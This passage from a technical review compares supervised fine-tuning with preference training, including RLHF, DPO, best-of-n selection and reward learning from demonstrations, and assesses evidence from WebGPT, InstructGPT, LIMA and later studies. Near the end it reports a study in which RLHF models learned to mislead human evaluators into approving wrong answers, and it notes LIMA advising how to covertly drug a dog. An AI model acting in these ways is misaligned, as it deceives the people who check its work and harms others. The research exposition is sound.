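The result against the demonstrators is the most informative for this question, because the people who wrote the answers and the people who compared them were given very similar criteria. A model that imitated the demonstrators perfectly would win 50% of the time with plain sampling. Nakano and colleagues conclude that human feedback was essential to reaching 56%, but acknowledge that an imitator could also pass 50% if its answers varied less in quality than the demonstrators'.

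The best-of-64 system had an advantage over SFT alone besides the preference data, because it could make 64 attempts at each question. This let it visit many more websites and keep whichever attempt turned out well. But the extra attempts would have been of little use without a reward model or a person to choose among them.

The SFT model could already write the answers that people preferred, since best-of-64 only selects from what it produces. Stiennon and colleagues give the KL divergence between best-of-$n$ and the original model as $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. For $n = 64$ this is about 3.2 nats, compared with 14 nats for their 6.7-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning. So a fairly small change in which answers a system gives can greatly change how often people prefer them.

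Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-64 was hardly better than best-of-64 alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest that this is because both methods exploit the same reward model, and because reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves less to choose from.

They also found that the size of the improvement depended on how well they had tuned the SFT model. Reinforcement learning initially had a larger advantage over SFT, but adjusting the number of passes through the demonstrations and the sampling temperature closed much of the gap. A comparison with a carelessly tuned SFT model will therefore exaggerate the benefit of preference training. They tuned the SFT model using human evaluations and reward-model scores, though, so its improvement also depended partly on preference data.

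### Following instructions of all kinds

Ouyang and colleagues extended the comparison to the wide range of requests OpenAI's customers sent to its models. They hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank answers. For each prompt in the ranking data, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking $K$ answers produces $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36.

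Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73.4% of the time. They also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the pretrained model it came from, at all three sizes tested (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters). A carefully written prompt with examples improved GPT-3, SFT improved it further, and RLHF improved it again.

The study's best-known result is that labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But that GPT-3 model had not been fine-tuned, so the result combines the benefits of SFT and RLHF. The 73.4% figure is a better measure of what RLHF added.

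Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of the people who supplied its training data. They hired a separate group of labellers who had produced none of that data, and this group ranked the models in much the same way. They also split the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These reward models predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on.

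RLHF also made the model worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by continuing to train on some pretraining text during RLHF, and labellers liked the resulting answers about as much as those from the model trained without that text.

Changing the references made about as much difference as adding preference training. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one GPT-3 model on FLAN and another on T0, two collections of public language tasks, using about a million examples from each. The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons against the SFT model, which was trained on about 13,000 prompts, and the T0 model won 26.8%, so the SFT model beat both by roughly as much as InstructGPT beat the SFT model. One reason is that public datasets tend to contain tasks that a program can easily score, such as classification,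 while about 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas.

These results also show that combining win rates from separate comparisons can give a wrong estimate. Against the SFT model, InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time and the FLAN model won 29.8%. From these figures, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but labellers who compared the two directly preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time. The estimate that the small feedback model would beat the larger supervised model on Reddit summaries 67% of the time may be too high for the same reason.

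### Would the same money have bought better demonstrations?

None of these studies trained another SFT model on extra demonstrations that cost as much as the comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues trained their supervised models on about 117,000 summaries that Reddit users had written for free. They trained their feedback models on the same summaries plus comparisons that took thousands of hours of paid labelling. Their results show that adding preference data helps, but not that labellers' time is better spent comparing summaries than writing them.

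(The supervised models also trained with lower numerical precision, by an oversight. Correcting this would have lowered their loss by about as much as making them less than 20% larger, which is a small effect next to the differences that labellers found.)

WebGPT allows a rough estimate of what more demonstrations would have achieved. Nakano and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations and found that each doubling raised the model's score from a reward model by about 0.13 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a win rate of $p$ corresponds to a lead of $\ln[p/(1-p)]$ points:

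- The 58% win rate from reinforcement learning corresponds to 0.32 points, or about 2.5 doublings. SFT would have needed nearly six times as many demonstrations to match it, or about 34,000.
- The 68% win rate from best-of-64 corresponds to 0.75 points, or nearly six doublings. SFT would have needed more than 300,000 demonstrations.

If a demonstration takes as long as a comparison, the labour that went into the 16,000 training comparisons could have produced 16,000 more demonstrations, making 22,000 in total. That is almost two doublings, which would produce a model that beats the original SFT model about 56% of the time. This is close to what reinforcement learning achieved but far below best-of-64. Demonstrations probably take longer, because someone has to research and write each answer, so the same labour would produce fewer of them and the estimate would be lower.

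This calculation assumes that the trend continues well beyond the study's 6,000 demonstrations. It also applies only to adding demonstrations of the same kind. LIMA, which used only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, raises the question of what better demonstrations could achieve.

### Tasks where comparisons add little

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, studied which tasks benefit from training on comparisons between answers. They used pairs of good and bad answers to train models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Some models learned to imitate only the good answer from each pair, using the usual SFT loss. Others learned to score the good answer higher than the bad one, as a reward model does.

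Askell and colleagues then tested whether each model could pick out the better answer. They took the imitating model's choice to be the answer to which it gave the higher average log probability per token. This test measures how well a model recognises good answers, not how well it writes them, but they expected reinforcement learning on more accurate scores to produce models that write better.

Learning from comparisons did much better on three tasks where quality is a matter of degree:

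- choosing the better of two summaries, using the human choices that Stiennon and colleagues had collected
- choosing the most sensible continuation of a description of an event
- judging which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it

The advantage on these tasks also tended to grow with the size of the model.

On six other tasks, where an answer is either right or wrong, the two methods did about equally well. These tasks were identifying working computer code, predicting the missing word in a passage, and answering four sets of moral questions.

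Part of the explanation is that imitation makes poor use of ranked data. A developer can train only on the best answers, which leaves little data, or on many answers of lower quality, which teaches the model to write mediocre ones. This problem doesn't arise when thousands of answers are simply correct. Askell and colleagues also point out that their models had already seen a great deal of similar code before the code task, which helped imitation. They suggest this may be why a separate study of maths problems, which used far less training data, had found a larger benefit from learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

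Learning from comparisons also had a weakness on code. The researchers had each model write many candidate programs and used the scores to choose one. With some models, the chosen program became less likely to work as the number of candidates grew. A larger pool is more likely to contain a faulty program that gets a high score by mistake.

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, found a similarly small benefit from DPO. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The table shows its accuracy on about 40,000 pairs of questions.

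| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| 3 passes of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 passes of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

The best combination got only about 73 more pairs right than SFT alone. Feng and Yang ran each version once, so chance could explain the difference.

We should expect a small difference here, because the two kinds of training use almost the same information. The preferred answer was the correct label and the rejected answer was the incorrect one. Let $z$ be the log probability of the correct label minus that of the incorrect label. With only two possible labels, the probability of the correct one is $\sigma(z)$. The SFT loss and the DPO loss, in the simplified form that the paper gives, are then

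$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\log \sigma(z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta z).$$

They differ only in the factor $\beta$. On a yes-or-no question, a model that has learned that "yes" is right learns nothing more from being told that "no" is wrong. The same is true of moral questions with two possible answers. An open-ended question has countless possible answers, so a reference answer gives much less information about which of the others are bad.

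In a second experiment, Feng and Yang trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from their first three lines. For DPO, Shakespeare's own continuation was the preferred answer and one of GPT-2's was the rejected answer. Of the three ways they tried of choosing pairs, two raised the average score by 0.19 and 0.28 points, and the third didn't raise it. A single model's score varied by about 0.28 points (one standard deviation) depending on the random numbers used for sampling, so these improvements are very small.

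The score was chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters a text shares with the reference. It doesn't measure which continuation a reader would prefer, and the study had no human judges. The study also used only 131 training sonnets and a very small model, so it is a poor guide to what preference training does for current chatbots.

### Results for newer models

Open models let researchers test each stage of training separately. For example, when Geng and colleagues trained the SFT-only version of Tülu 3 on the Tülu 3 developers' preference data, its benchmark average rose by about six points. No people judged the answers, so this result is better evidence that preference training improves a model's measured abilities than that people prefer its answers.

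Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, used both an automatic judge and people. The paper proposes a new preference training method, COALA, but also compares SFT with DPO. The next table gives each model's win rate against GPT-4, as judged by GPT-4o and corrected for length. The datasets are EduFeedback (conversations between students and tutors), IMDb (film reviews), and UltraFeedback (answers to general prompts).

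| Model | EduFeedback: SFT | EduFeedback: DPO | IMDb: SFT | IMDb: DPO | UltraFeedback: SFT | UltraFeedback: DPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 6.8 | 24.2 | 8.4 | 24.3 | 6.2 | 17.7 |
| Dolphin-7B | 17.4 | 34.7 | 16.2 | 33.9 | 14.9 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9 | 40.7 | 8.2 | 21.8 | 7.4 | 18.9 |

DPO's win rate was between 1.8 and 3.7 times as high as SFT's in all nine cases. Answer length can't explain much of this difference, because the win rates were corrected for it. But the SFT models had only one pass through the data, and Nakano and colleagues had found that tuning the number of passes matters.

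The largest improvement, Llama's on EduFeedback, also came from data without human preferences. GPT-4o wrote the conversations. Feng and Pilanci treated the tutor's first reply as preferred and a later reply as rejected, assuming that the first answers the student's question more directly. GPT-4o also judged the results, so it may have favoured answers in its own style.

In the human test, 107 volunteers chose between answers from SFT, DPO, COALA and ORPO without knowing which method had produced each answer. ORPO combines the SFT loss and a preference loss in a single stage of training. Fifty of the volunteers came from a deep learning class, and the rest worked in the technology sector.

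| Method | Share of choices, EduFeedback | Share of choices, IMDb |
|---|---:|---:|
| SFT | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| ORPO | 15.5% | 20.1% |
| DPO | 28.8% | 24.8% |
| COALA | 39.1% | 42.7% |

These figures are shares of choices among more than two methods, not head-to-head win rates. If we count only the choices that went to SFT or DPO, DPO received 63% of them on EduFeedback and 67% on IMDb. Both percentages are within the range that human judges produced for WebGPT in 2021. COALA did best, but it is the paper's own method, so independent tests would be more convincing.

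On EduFeedback, GPT-4o gave ORPO a higher win rate than SFT with all three models: 17.0% against 6.8% for Mistral, 25.1% against 17.4% for Dolphin, and 23.9% against 10.9% for Llama. But the volunteers chose ORPO's answers slightly less often than SFT's. An automatic judge can therefore show a large benefit from preference training even when people don't prefer the resulting answers.

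## Could better supervised training make preference data unnecessary?

Most of the experiments so far compared preference training with SFT that used the standard loss and whatever references were available. Better references or a better loss might have closed some of the gap without preference data.

In principle, better reference answers could close the whole gap. Once preference training has produced a model whose answers people like, another developer could collect a huge number of those answers and use them as references for SFT. If the new model matched their distribution exactly, people would like its answers just as much. The supervised loss therefore doesn't prevent a model from writing answers that people prefer. The difficulty is finding such references without asking anyone which answers are better.

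### A thousand chosen examples

In LIMA, the best-known attempt, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's pretrained LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, without a reward model or preference training. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning only teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough.

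The researchers trained LIMA on 400 answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit, 50 examples from a collection of language tasks, and 200 answers they wrote themselves in a consistent style. Crowdworkers then compared LIMA with the April 2023 versions of other models on 300 new prompts. For each pair of answers, they could pick the better one or say that neither was significantly better.

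| Opponent | LIMA better or equal | Opponent better |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% | 57% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% | 54% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% | 42% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 65% | 35% |

The middle column counts ties as wins for LIMA. Bard won more of its comparisons with LIMA than it lost, so over 16% of them must have been ties. LIMA therefore lost to three of these four opponents, but it beat DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

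That result shows that a model with good SFT can beat a model with RLHF, but the two started from different pretrained models, so it doesn't show that RLHF adds nothing. Zhou and colleagues did not train LIMA further on preference data, which would have tested this directly. Their comparison with Alpaca 65B is better controlled because both models started from the same LLaMA model. Crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA even though Alpaca went through SFT on 52,000 examples, so the choice of references mattered more than their number.

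Smaller experiments had similar results. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers and had ChatGPT grade the models' responses from 1 to 6. Filtering the answers for quality and style raised the average grade by about half a point. Using up to 16 times as many filtered answers made no clear difference.

However, LIMA's training data did reflect preferences, because readers' votes helped select 550 of its 1,000 examples. For each Stack Exchange question, Zhou and colleagues took the answer with the most votes, and only if its score was at least 10. They chose the creative writing from Reddit's most upvoted posts. They didn't train a reward model on those votes, but selecting examples by votes kept many answers that readers disliked out of the training data.

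LIMA also had weaknesses that the win rates don't show. It failed 6 of 50 prompts that the researchers checked by hand, and it responded unsafely to about a fifth of 30 sensitive prompts. When a user wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog without being noticed, LIMA recommended a medicine. In 6 of 10 longer conversations, it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. Better references fixed much of this problem with longer conversations, as adding 30 example conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than commercial products and that such careful examples are hard to write in large numbers.

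Later work suggests that fine-tuning can teach more than style. In the study of loss functions described earlier, Li and colleagues used puzzles in which keyboard characters form the shapes of letters. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved none of them before SFT and 35.2% afterwards. A thousand examples may be enough to bring out abilities a model already has, but not to teach it an unfamiliar task.

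### Changing the loss

Developers could also keep the references and change how the model learns from them. Li and colleagues did this with a loss of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the reference token. The gradient on that token's raw score is then $p$ times the gradient with the log loss. For a token with a probability of 0.05, the gradient with the log loss is 20 times as large.

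The two losses also have different best solutions. Suppose 70% of writers use the right word at some point in an answer and 30% use the same wrong word. If the model gives the right word probability $q$ and the wrong one $1-q$, the average value of the alternative loss is

$$1 - 0.7q - 0.3(1-q) = 0.7 - 0.4q.$$

This is smallest at $q = 1$, so the model learns to use the right word every time. With the log loss, it would learn to copy the 70/30 split. The alternative has much the same effect as sampling at temperature 0 and shares its weakness, because the model follows the majority of writers regardless of what readers would prefer.

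The alternative loss did better than the log loss on maths, about as well on medical questions and worse on the puzzles. Li and colleagues relate this to the average probability that models gave to the reference tokens before SFT, which was roughly 0.8 for maths, 0.5 for medical questions and 0.01 for the puzzles. The Qwen model that solved 35.2% of the puzzles after SFT with the log loss solved none with the alternative. A model that gives nearly every correct token a tiny probability learns little from a loss that mostly ignores unlikely tokens.

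They also trained two versions of Qwen models of several sizes on general instructions, one with the log loss and one with the alternative, and compared them on AlpacaEval 2. The log loss did better at 3 billion parameters and the alternative at 14 billion. This result is the most relevant to preference, but a language model judged the answers. Both versions also had only SFT, so the result shows that the standard loss can be improved on, but not that a better loss would match preference training.

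### Training on the best of several answers

Another approach is to have the model write its own references. It produces $n$ answers to each prompt, a judge picks the best, and SFT trains the model on that answer. The loss is still the ordinary supervised one, but the judge's selection reintroduces a preference signal.

Suppose the judge ranks answers by a score with no ties, and let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. Choosing the best of $n$ makes that answer

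$$n\,u^{\,n-1}$$

times as common in the training data as in the model's ordinary output. With $n = 4$, the very best answers become four times as common, and an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes half as common.

Model P, from the ibuprofen example, leaves out "not" half the time. If it writes four answers, all four will lack the warning only one time in 16. A judge who always prefers an answer with the warning will therefore choose one about 94% of the time, and a model that learned to match the chosen answers would include the warning just as often. This improvement comes entirely from the judge's preference, because if the judge picked at random, the figure would stay at 50% however many answers the model wrote.

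The judge could be a person, a reward model or, for a maths problem, a program that checks the result. It could also be a similarity score, as in the experiments with BLEU and embedding rewards, but those scores have faults. Only a checking program removes the need for both preferences and references, and it works only where a program can check whether an answer is good. WebGPT's best-of-64 system used the same kind of selection but did not train on the selected answers. SFT on those answers could give a model some of the benefit without needing 64 attempts at every question.

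But this method throws away the rejected answers, which preference training would use.

### Treating the written answer as the winner

References can also supply comparisons without a judge, if developers assume that the written answer is better than the model's own. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, used this idea to learn a reward model from demonstrations alone. (This is a different team from the one that changed the SFT loss.)

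Their approach is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward from examples of good behaviour. It looks for a reward function whose best model, allowing for a KL penalty, gives the demonstrations a high likelihood. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as the SFT objective with one extra constraint, that the model must be optimal for some reward. In each round, the language model writes an answer $\tilde{y}$ to a prompt that has a demonstration $y^*$. Training the reward model then increases

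$$r_\phi(x, y^*) - r_\phi(x, \tilde{y}),$$

and the language model adjusts to the new reward before the next round.

The constraint matters only if the reward function is limited. Any model that gives every answer some probability is the exact optimum for the reward $\beta \log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)]$, so if the reward model could represent all such functions, the best solution would be the same as with SFT.

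Limiting the rewards protects what the model learned in pretraining from being overwritten by a few examples. Suppose a model gives three answers equal probability, and the data contains only the third. SFT pushes the third answer's probability to 100%. If rewards must lie between 0 and $2\beta$, the reward method raises it only to $e^2/(e^2 + 2)$, or about 79%, and leaves about 11% for each of the others.

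To test whether the method picks up preferences, Li, Li and colleagues took a dataset of compared answers and trained all the models on only the preferred ones. On new pairs, the SFT model gave the rejected answers higher probabilities than the preferred ones, while the models trained with the reward method gave the preferred answers higher probabilities.

The method also raised the average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which mainly tests knowledge and reasoning, from 59.47% to 61.03%. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) reports further gains from demonstrations alone, on that leaderboard and a benchmark for reward models. But neither benchmark measures whether people prefer the resulting answers.

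*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) came closer to testing that. Its reward depends on only eight numbers for each answer, including its length, its mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier uses these numbers to estimate the probability that an answer is a demonstration rather than one the model generated, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability.

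The demonstrations were 4,000 answers written for either adults or children. The table shows win rates against the original model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with ties excluded.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---:|
| SFT | 79.0% |
| Learned reward | 72.1% |
| SFT, then learned reward | 85.8% |
| SFT, then DPO (demonstrations preferred to the model's answers) | 82.0% |
| SFT, then the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward | 73.8% |

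The learned reward used the same demonstrations as SFT and still improved the SFT model, so SFT had not extracted everything useful from them. But the results varied between models. With a Gemma model, the learned reward raised the win rate from 50.1% after SFT to 61.8%, while simply using the helpfulness and harmlessness scores raised it to 75.9%.

Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 rather than people wrote the demonstrations for this experiment. Another language model judged the answers, and a third supplied the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Those models were probably trained partly on preference data, so although the method avoids collecting new comparisons for the task, it may still depend on comparisons that other developers collected.

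The reward also became unreliable when Wiliński and colleagues kept the classifier fixed during reinforcement learning. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By then, the classifier scored a demonstration above one of the model's answers only about 8% of the time, and the win rate was 58.1%, well below that of SFT alone. Retraining the classifier on the model's latest answers prevented this and produced the 85.8% win rate in the table.

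Human references aren't always better than a model's answers, as the news summaries and Llama 2's demonstrations showed. When the model's answer is better, treating the reference as the winner teaches the reward model the wrong preference, and retraining doesn't fix this. The reward model may also learn to recognise human writing instead of good writing. A person who compares the two answers can choose the model's when it is better.

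### Why would a separate reward model help?

Training a reward model on human comparisons and then using reinforcement learning usually works better than training the language model directly on those comparisons. It is not obvious why. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. Having the language model write new answers doesn't add any human judgments either.

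They prove that the two approaches give the same result in an idealised case. A language model can act as a reward model, with its log probability for an answer as the score. Suppose a separate reward model can represent exactly the same set of scores, and training always finds the best solution. Then fitting the reward model to the comparisons and optimising the language model for it gives the same model as fitting the language model to the comparisons directly. This version uses a bonus for varied answers in place of the KL penalty. With the KL penalty, RLHF and DPO also have the same solution, if the language model can represent it.

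This result doesn't show that reference answers are enough, because both approaches use the same preference data and the likelihood is that of the judges' choices, not of human-written answers.

A second result does concern demonstrations. Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, treats each demonstration as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. Swamy and colleagues study a linear version, which uses the difference between the two scores directly instead of passing it through the logistic function $\sigma$. Its gradient is the SFT gradient plus a term that lowers the probability of the model's own answers. But the average of that term is proportional to

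$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. So on average, each update is the same as in SFT, and the model's own answers add only noise.

The proof shows that contrasting demonstrations with the model's own answers isn't enough by itself to improve on SFT. It doesn't cover a separate reward limited to eight features or the usual version of SPIN, which gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

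### Testing the explanations

To find out why practice differs from the idealised case, Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They tested two ways of using the same human comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. In offline training, they applied DPO directly to the comparisons. In online training, they first fitted a reward model to the comparisons. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries.

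Because both methods used DPO, a difference between optimisation algorithms couldn't explain the result. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training had a win rate about 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly the same when they used less preference data. A round of online training even improved a model that had already been through offline DPO on the same comparisons. They considered five existing or possible explanations:

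- **The model's own answers are more informative.** The labels on these answers come from a reward model that learned from the original comparisons, so they contain no new human judgments.
- **Online training keeps the model closer to its starting point.** Both methods used the same form of regularisation, and earlier studies had found that adding a KL penalty computed on the model's own answers didn't fully close the gap.
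- **More samples make a good solution easier to find.** Nearly tripling the amount of online training data, by adding new prompts, barely changed the win rate.
- **Reward models make better use of varied data.** When all the compared summaries came from the SFT model, online training still improved the offline DPO model. (Starting from the SFT model, though, it only matched offline DPO.)
- **Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers.** They did, but they were also more accurate on new pairs of the familiar kind, which this explanation doesn't account for.

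Swamy and colleagues favour a sixth explanation, that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. They give the example of a maze, where you can judge a route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction.

If people's preferences follow a fairly simple rule, a reward model may learn it from relatively few comparisons. The reward model adds no information beyond those comparisons, but it limits reinforcement learning's search to language models that are optimal for some simple reward. Offline training has to search among all the models that could fit the comparisons, including many whose behaviour no simple rule would explain.

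Some of the evidence supports this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the language model picked its best summaries nearly as well as reward models of the same size. The explanation also predicts that the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is no simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this by asking for two-word summaries, and online training raised the win rate by at most about one point. In another test, they used ROUGE-L instead of a judge to label the pairs and measure the results. Online training gave no improvement, while a second pass of offline DPO gave a slight one.

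The results of these two tests have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to predict how well a summary matched a human reference that it couldn't see. It may have been too inaccurate to help, and any theory in which RLHF needs a good reward model would predict the same result. The experiments cover only one kind of task, and GPT-4o was the judge in most of them. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

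### When the reward model is the weak point

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that neither RLHF nor DPO is always better. They first assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, and ask what each model can represent.

| Reward model can represent people's preferences | Language model can represent the best solution | Result |
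|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO do equally well |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well as DPO |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| No | No | Either can do better |

In the second case, RLHF learns the right reward and then finds the best available language model. DPO finds the language model that best fits the comparisons, which may not write the best answers. In the third case, RLHF optimises for the wrong reward, while DPO avoids the faulty reward model.

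They then show that RLHF can have an advantage with limited data even when both models can represent the right solution. In their example, an answer consists of two tokens, and the part of the reward that has to be learned depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model can exploit this simplicity, but the language model can't, because the best choice of first token also depends on what is likely to come next, which can involve all $d$ features.

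With $n$ comparisons and $d$ features, of which $k$ matter, the error in the learned reward is at most about $k \log d / n$ for the reward model and about $d/n$ for DPO. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model's figure is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. But reaching it requires a method that isn't computationally practical in general. The practical method has a weaker guarantee, which doesn't establish an advantage over DPO with the large amounts of data that the proof of DPO's limit covers.

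Their experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) mostly fit the theory. RLHF did better than an online form of DPO when the reward model was perfect and half of the language model's layers were frozen. DPO did better when the reward model was weak and the language model was fully trainable. When Shi and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons, a separate reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit score.

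This is consistent with Swamy and colleagues' view that learning to score answers can be easier than learning to write them. It adds that a simple reward model helps only if it can still capture what people want. Both papers explain how best to use preference data, and neither explains how to do without it.

### When are good references enough?

Developers can do without new preference comparisons when good answers already exist or a program can identify them. SFT then works best if the model already has the knowledge and skills that the references draw on. Learning a reward from the references can also help, provided the writers are clearly better than the model, so that it is usually right to treat the reference as better than the model's own answer. A small model that learns from a much stronger one often meets these conditions, although preference training may have shaped the stronger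 model's answers.

Preference comparisons become more valuable as the model's answers approach the quality of the human-written references, because readers may then prefer the model's answer. Comparisons are also valuable when the writers share a habit that readers dislike, since neither more references nor a loss that favors the writers' most common kind of answer will remove it. But comparisons help only if the judges can tell good answers from bad ones and there are enough comparisons to learn what the judges prefer.

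Ease of collection also affects the choice between demonstrations and preference data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, says preference data is widely used largely because annotators can easily produce it in quantity, but that demonstrations can often provide richer information, particularly for personalised or open-ended tasks. Developers can also use both. *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* argues that demonstrations and comparisons reflect people's preferences in different ways, and proposes learning a single reward from both.

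## Do recorded preferences match what actually helps people?

A recorded choice, like a reference answer, is a proxy for what helps people. A rater reads two answers and picks one, usually without having to act on either. A reward model learns to predict these picks, and the language model is then trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Each step can introduce errors, and training the language model can amplify them.

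Suppose raters who have never heard of warfarin compare two answers about taking it with ibuprofen. One confidently states that the combination is fine, and the other hesitantly suggests asking a pharmacist. If most raters choose the confident answer, the reward model may learn to score confident answers higher. Training could then produce a model that sounds confident on every topic, including those where it is wrong.

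### What raters miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested which faults affect people's ratings. Crowdworkers checked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, and a separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less. Refusals are easier to spot than factual errors, which take work to check. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94).

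In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked some of the answers for factual errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed many of the errors, and missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68. Better answers may also sound more assertive, so that correlation alone doesn't show that crowdworkers reward confidence, but the errors they missed suggest that tone affects their judgment.

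Training can make this problem worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that RLHF increased people's approval of a model's answers without necessarily making the answers more correct. On a question-answering task, evaluators misjudged whether answers were correct 42.9% of the time before RLHF and 58.5% afterwards, which is worse than chance. With a more general reward model, the error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. Models trained with a more accurate reward misled people far less often, so the main problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

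### Disagreement and shared mistakes

Raters also disagree with one another. In one set of comparisons of Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient labellers on the easiest pairs. When researchers discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that much of the disagreement arose because one person had noticed something another had missed.

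Combining several labellers' choices reduces this kind of error. On part of the training data, a single labeller agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labellers did so 77% of the time. That is close to the roughly 78% expected if the labellers made errors independently.

A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most raters share. If most people trust a false answer that is stated confidently, adding more raters only makes the wrong result look more certain.

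A split vote can also mean that neither answer is better. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) describe a post from the same Reddit data about planning a road trip, for which two summaries got 11 votes each. By contrast, for a post about dating a married man, all 22 raters chose the summary that mentioned his separation from his wife.

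### What the reward model learns from these choices

A reward model can exaggerate a tendency in the raters' choices. In the Reddit study, people and the larger reward model both favoured longer summaries, but the reward model's bias was stronger. When a labeller improved a summary by shortening it, people chose the new version 76.4% of the time, while Stiennon and colleagues report only 62.6% for the reward model. (The 66% given earlier comes from the paper's appendix.)

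The choice of comparisons also affects what a reward model learns. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models, each on 2,000 comparisons with a different level of agreement, and measured how closely each model's scores followed experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Comparisons used for training | Coherence | Factual consistency | Relevance |
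|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Balanced range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The reward model trained on a balanced range of cases best predicted people's choices on new pairs. But its scores followed factual consistency less than half as closely as those of the model trained on the clearest cases. A developer who selected a reward model only by how well it predicted choices would have picked one that was poor at detecting factual errors.

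Better predictions don't always lead to better training either. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out a judgment before choosing between two answers. These models ranked answers much better than ordinary reward models. But when the researchers turned the models' choices into probabilities and used those as rewards, the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was only 31.4%, compared with 30.5% with ordinary reward models. Rewarding each answer for the number of other answers it beat raised the win rate to 36.4%. A language model judged the answers, so these results don't show how much people would notice the difference.

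### What happens when training pushes too hard

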